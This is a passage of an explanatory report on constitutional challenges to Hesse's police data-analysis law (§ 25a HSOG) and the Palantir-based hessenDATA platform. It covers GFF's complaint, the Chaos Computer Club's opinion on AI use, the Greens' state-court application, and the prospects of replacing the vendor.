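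Under the judgment, a law that refers to preparatory offences must also require at least an identifiable danger to the interest that the offence protects, and Hesse did not add this condition. Singelnstein's objection holds on that ground alone. His further claim that the result amounts to analysis without any cause is overstated, since police still need facts suggesting that someone intends to commit a serious offence.

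### A right to check without a duty

GFF's objection about oversight applies to all three grounds, including the first. In its 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the court required regular checks of covert surveillance, no more than about two years apart, to make up for people's poor chances of suing. Hesse's spot checks are optional. The state's data protection commissioner keeps his general powers but has no duty to use them on hessenDATA.

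Unlike the complainants in 2023, Singelnstein examines each of the other laws that might supply the missing safeguards. Another provision in the police act requires spot checks, but it covers other covert measures. Logs help only if someone reads them, and impact assessments and consultation with the commissioner are meant to happen before a system starts, whereas hessenDATA has been running for years.

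Hesse can reply that the commissioner may inspect the platform whenever he wishes, and that the court accepted random checks and a division of work between data protection officers. Roßnagel's promise to monitor how the law is used helps neither side much, because he gave no verdict on the text and the promise does not bind his successors. The earlier case law requires regular checks, and the new law does not guarantee them because the commissioner can choose not to inspect. The lack of mandatory checks is probably GFF's safest argument, and parliament could meet it by replacing "may" with "must" and setting an interval. GFF's demand that the state also monitor how the software develops is less certain, since the court held only that complex methods may make such monitoring necessary.

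### Is the merged database itself unconstitutional?

All of these arguments concern the analysis. GFF's list of challenged clauses omits the first sentence of § 25a, which allows police to merge the data. Singelnstein treats automatic merging only as something that makes the later analysis more severe.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the debate has largely overlooked this first step. Instead of linking databases for a single search, police can keep the merged data as a permanent pool, including records on victims, witnesses and uninvolved people. He regards the pool as a separate and serious interference with fundamental rights. He considers existing and planned German laws unconstitutional even before police run a search, because they set neither a threshold for adding someone's data to the pool nor a time limit for keeping it there. On this view, the state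 interferes with the burglary witness's rights when her case file enters the pool, even if police never analyse it.

This goes well beyond the 2023 judgment, which focused on people whose data the software uses in an analysis. Botta has some support from the court's October 2024 ruling on deleting data from closed cases. Hesse could reply that the police already hold the data lawfully in separate systems and may analyse the pool only on one of the three grounds. Botta's claim about time limits is also too broad for Hesse, where traffic data may normally stay on the platform for only two years.

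The deadline for a direct challenge to the 2023 merging clause passed on 11 July 2024, so Botta's argument can affect GFF's case only if the judges take it up themselves. If they accepted it, it would have greater consequences than any argument in the complaint. Police could no longer keep everyone's records merged in advance, even for analyses under the first ground, whose threshold GFF accepts, unless parliament first decided whose data may enter the pool and for how long.

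## Which further challenges has GFF brought or announced, and where do they stand?

When the court ruled in February 2023, GFF already had another complaint pending against the police act of North Rhine-Westphalia. It has since filed two more, against Hesse in 2024 and Bavaria in 2025, and both are still pending as of December 2026. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer who coordinates cases at GFF, said in an interview with Eickstädt and Kurz (2026), *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, that GFF returned to court because, in its view, Hesse's new law did not meet the court's standards.

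GFF picks cases that can produce a ruling on a question of principle, so its aim in Hesse goes beyond helping the six complainants. It announced the new complaint as an attempt to bring data mining back within the Basic Law "once and for all". People must often go through the lower courts before turning to the Constitutional Court, but they can challenge a police law directly if it permits secret measures, because they may never learn of a measure they could sue over.

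### The Hessian complaint since June 2024

The six complainants, among them Başay-Yıldız and Hanke, filed on 21 June 2024. The file number is almost certainly 1 BvR 1557/24, which appears on an opinion about § 25a that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, sent to the court in March 2026. The opinion does not name the complainants, but the number dates from 2024 and the subject matches their complaint. In September 2026, Bäuerle also counted complaints against only two of the provisions passed since the 2023 ruling, which is consistent with GFF's cases against Hesse and Bavaria.

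The court has served the complaint on the other parties, according to GFF's overview of its cases, which gives the Hessian side a chance to respond. The judges usually skip this step when they reject a complaint at once, so they seem to be taking this one seriously, though serving the complaint does not show which side they favor. The court received 4,722 complaints in 2025 and accepts only a small share for decision. No hearing date is known.

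### Hesse opens the analysis to AI

While the complaint was pending, Hesse changed § 25a again. On 1 October 2024, the CDU, now governing with the SPD, introduced a security bill on video surveillance, drones and police custody. An amendment on 5 December, after the public hearing, added new rules on AI. The interior committee refused to hold a hearing on the amendment on 10 December, and parliament passed the law on 12 December. This account comes from Brock Müller Ziegenbein, the law firm that later challenged the law for the Greens.

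The decisive change for data analysis took effect on 2 February 2025. Parliament removed the 2023 version's requirement for a rule-based sequence of steps defined by people. According to the explanatory notes, the deletion was meant to make clear that police may now use AI systems. The drafters expected AI to merge different data formats faster, identify networks of offenders and find leads in unstructured data. The coalition had agreed in December 2023 to extend hessenDATA in this way.

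According to the 2023 notes, the software does not process the text of intercepted calls and messages until police have prepared it. That assurance will be hard to keep if "unstructured data" includes such text.

The deletion also made moot GFF's dispute with Hesse over whether the phrase about rule-based steps excluded self-learning systems. Hesse kept its crime-prevention ground, which applies before there is an identifiable danger, but dropped the only wording that might have met the court's demand to rule out self-learning systems at that stage. This is the clearest conflict between the current § 25a and the judgment.

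The drafters referred to the limits in the EU's AI Act. Brock Müller Ziegenbein answer that the Act applies in addition to the constitution. They also say that the notes do not mention the requirements for AI that the Constitutional Court set in its ruling on this section.

The amendment created no express power to train AI on police data, but it did not restrict such training either. In the Chaos Computer Club's opinion, Kurz and colleagues treat it as unrestricted. They find no rules on anonymising the data, on how old the data may be or on what a vendor's staff may do with them. A trained model cannot fully "unlearn" a record, so a person's right to have false data corrected or deleted would lose much of its value. Kurz and colleagues only presume that Palantir's staff carry out such training in Hesse.

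GFF says its complaint is against the 2023 amendment and does not mention extending the complaint to the December 2024 law. The one-year period for challenging the AI change directly ended in early February 2026. The judges may therefore have to assess a limit on methods that is no longer in the law. GFF's objections to the data sources, the thresholds and the administrative regulation are unaffected, since the December 2024 law apparently did not change those parts of § 25a.

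### What the Chaos Computer Club told the court

The opinion, dated 27 March 2026, deals with the current version of § 25a, so the judges have arguments about AI before them even if GFF did not extend its complaint. The Club supported GFF's complaint against Bavaria, so it is not a neutral expert.

Kurz and colleagues argue that under the statute, the severity of the interference depends on the technology. The law does not specify how strongly the software weights a link between two people, how close a match must be to count as a hit, or whether the program works with probabilities. These depend on configuration, training and updates, and the vendor is involved in all three. Two very different systems could therefore both comply with § 25a. Since the court judges a law by its wording, this is a good reason to assume the most serious case.

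The opinion also supports GFF's complaint about weak oversight with a technical objection. Hesse requires logs of who accesses the platform, but not of what happens inside it. An inspector could see that an officer ran a search on a certain day, but not reconstruct which records the software linked or which version was running. The police must consult the data protection commissioner before a substantial change, but it is unclear who decides whether an update is substantial. Bavaria once had Fraunhofer SIT, an IT security research institute, examine its version of Gotham. The examination cost €430,000, covered one version and did not estimate how often the software raises false matches. As far as is publicly known, nobody has examined the source code in Hesse.

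Citing reporting by the broadcasters NDR and WDR, Kurz and colleagues write that after the 2023 ruling Hesse hid certain hits from the roughly 2,000 officers with access but did not reduce the data in the system, and that the software went on processing the underlying records. A burglary witness recorded in the incident system might then be protected only by a filter on what officers see. This could matter a great deal if the judges can confirm it.

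According to the same reporting, police use hessenDATA 15,000 times a year, or about 60 times each working day. Kurz and colleagues infer that police use it for everyday work and not only in the serious situations the law describes. The number alone cannot prove this, because it does not show why police ran each search. But it is slightly higher than the figure the ministry gave for the old version, so the stricter 2023 wording does not seem to have reduced use, unless the two figures count different things.

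Under Hesse's amended law on help for people with mental illness, hospitals must tell the police before they release certain patients they had held as a danger to others, and must pass on the information needed to assess the risk. Kurz and colleagues also warn in their opinion that these data can end up in the analysis, and they want the law to exclude all health data.

The Club also makes some demands that go well beyond the 2023 judgment. It wants police to use only independent open-source software, delete AI systems they have already trained, and notify the people affected. The judges could accept most of the technical criticism without ordering any of this.

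### The Greens go to the state's own court

Separately, the Green group in the Hessian parliament applied on 18 June 2025 to the Staatsgerichtshof, the state's constitutional court, for a review of the police act as amended in December 2024. In addition to § 25a, the group is challenging rules on AI-supported video surveillance, camera surveillance of places that people avoid, longer police custody and a clause that makes the public's sense of security a police concern.

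The procedure is called abstract judicial review (*abstrakte Normenkontrolle*), and it differs from GFF's complaint in three respects:

| | GFF's constitutional complaint | The Greens' application |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bring it | People who are reasonably likely to be affected | Among others, a parliamentary group |
| What they must show | A possible breach of their own fundamental rights | Doubts about whether the law is valid |
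| Standard of review | The Basic Law | Hesse's constitution, which has its own right to informational self-determination in Article 12a |

The Greens ask the court to void all of § 25a, but their reasoning concerns the use of AI. Their lawyers argue that deleting a restriction cannot replace a proper authorisation with its own conditions and safeguards. They add that the text leaves unclear whether parliament meant to legalise functions Gotham already had or to allow a new product. They also object that police may use AI to prevent offences of merely "considerable significance", and that the law neither gives priority to software developed by the state nor regulates how police must supervise a private vendor's system.

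The Greens' application and the Club's opinion differ on whether § 25a contains safeguards against discrimination. The Greens' lawyers, Brock Müller Ziegenbein, wrote in June 2025 that it had none. Nine months later, Kurz and colleagues quoted a clause in § 25a(6) requiring police to ensure that discriminatory algorithms are neither developed nor used. Either the Greens' lawyers thought the clause too weak to count, or parliament added it in the meantime. Kurz and colleagues welcome the clause but expect it to remain a good intention, because police records already over-represent minorities whom officers stop more often.

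The Greens are challenging a section they helped write in 2023 as the CDU's coalition partner. That was also done through a late amendment without a hearing. By concentrating on AI, they can defend most of their 2023 work. But their lawyers quote Bäuerle's phrase "wordy sham restriction", and the ground for offences of considerable significance dates from 2023. This is politically awkward but does not affect whether the current law is valid.

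No decision by the Staatsgerichtshof is known as of early December 2026.

### Other states and the federal level

GFF has filed three complaints over police data analysis since its original cases against Hesse and Hamburg:

| Law | Filed | Main objection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police act of North Rhine-Westphalia | October 2022 | Police could analyse vast amounts of data from many sources to prevent crime | Closed: the court declined to hear it in February 2026 |
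| Hesse, § 25a HSOG (2023 version) | June 2024 | Weak limits and thresholds, with essential rules left to the executive | Pending, served on the other parties |
| Bavaria, Article 61a of the Police Tasks Act | July 2025 | Analysis of vast amounts of data, including data on people who gave police no cause to investigate | Pending |

GFF got no ruling on the merits in North Rhine-Westphalia. The state extensively rewrote its law around the start of 2026, and Görlitz says this disposed of the case. Police there may still use Gotham under the new rules. A direct complaint against those rules would have to reach the court within a year of their taking effect, so the deadline falls this winter. Hesse's parliament could try to end GFF's pending case in the same way. Its small change of December 2024 evidently did not end the case, because the Club sent its opinion more than a year later.

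The Bavarian complaint concerns VeRA, another platform based on Gotham. According to GFF, Bavaria's police used it for at least a year without any legal basis before the state passed Article 61a.

GFF has also submitted statements on proposed legislation, commenting on Saxony-Anhalt's plans in May 2025 and Baden-Württemberg's in August 2025. In April 2026 it commented on drafts by the federal justice and interior ministries that would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and law enforcement agencies to use automated data analysis. In its overview, GFF neither lists nor announces a complaint against any of these projects or against Hamburg's revised § 49.

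### Would the case still matter without Palantir?

Hesse may soon stop using the disputed software. Its licence is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Frankfurter Rundschau's *Hessen wohl vor Ausstieg aus Palantir* reported that Interior Minister Roman Poseck (CDU) was "very open" to a European replacement in August 2026, and that his coalition partner, the SPD, would find it hard to support an extension. A month later, *Umstrittene Polizei-Software* (Rath, 2026) described Poseck as ready to give up the current software but still waiting for the rival program to improve.

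North Rhine-Westphalia has decided to replace Palantir with Lens, a program by the Munich company Celonis, when its contract ends in October 2027, according to Monroy's *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (2026). Kurz and colleagues had warned in March that proprietary data formats and high migration costs made it barely feasible for Hesse to leave Palantir. North Rhine-Westphalia's decision suggests that they were too pessimistic, although the state has not yet made the switch. Bavaria, however, wants to extend its contract, according to dpa-AFX's *Bayern will Polizeisoftware-Vertrag mit Palantir verlängern* (2026).

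GFF's complaint would still matter if the police changed vendors. Section 25a names no product, so it would let police run the same searches on the same data with Lens or any other program. Monroy quotes Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digitale Gesellschaft, who told a newspaper that the core problem is automated data processing, not one company with a bad reputation. A European supplier would mainly ease the worry about access by foreign states, which the court raised in 2023 and the Greens' lawyers raise again.

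If the judges accept GFF's objections to the thresholds, parliament would have to narrow or drop the grounds of identifiable danger and crime prevention. Most analyses under the old version served crime prevention, so if that is still true, the ruling could affect most searches. The court could again leave the law in force temporarily under conditions it sets.

If the court rules before Hesse signs a new contract, the ministry could learn whether its next platform must label every record by origin or do without self-learning functions in crime prevention. If the ruling comes later, Hesse may have to rebuild a system it has just paid for.
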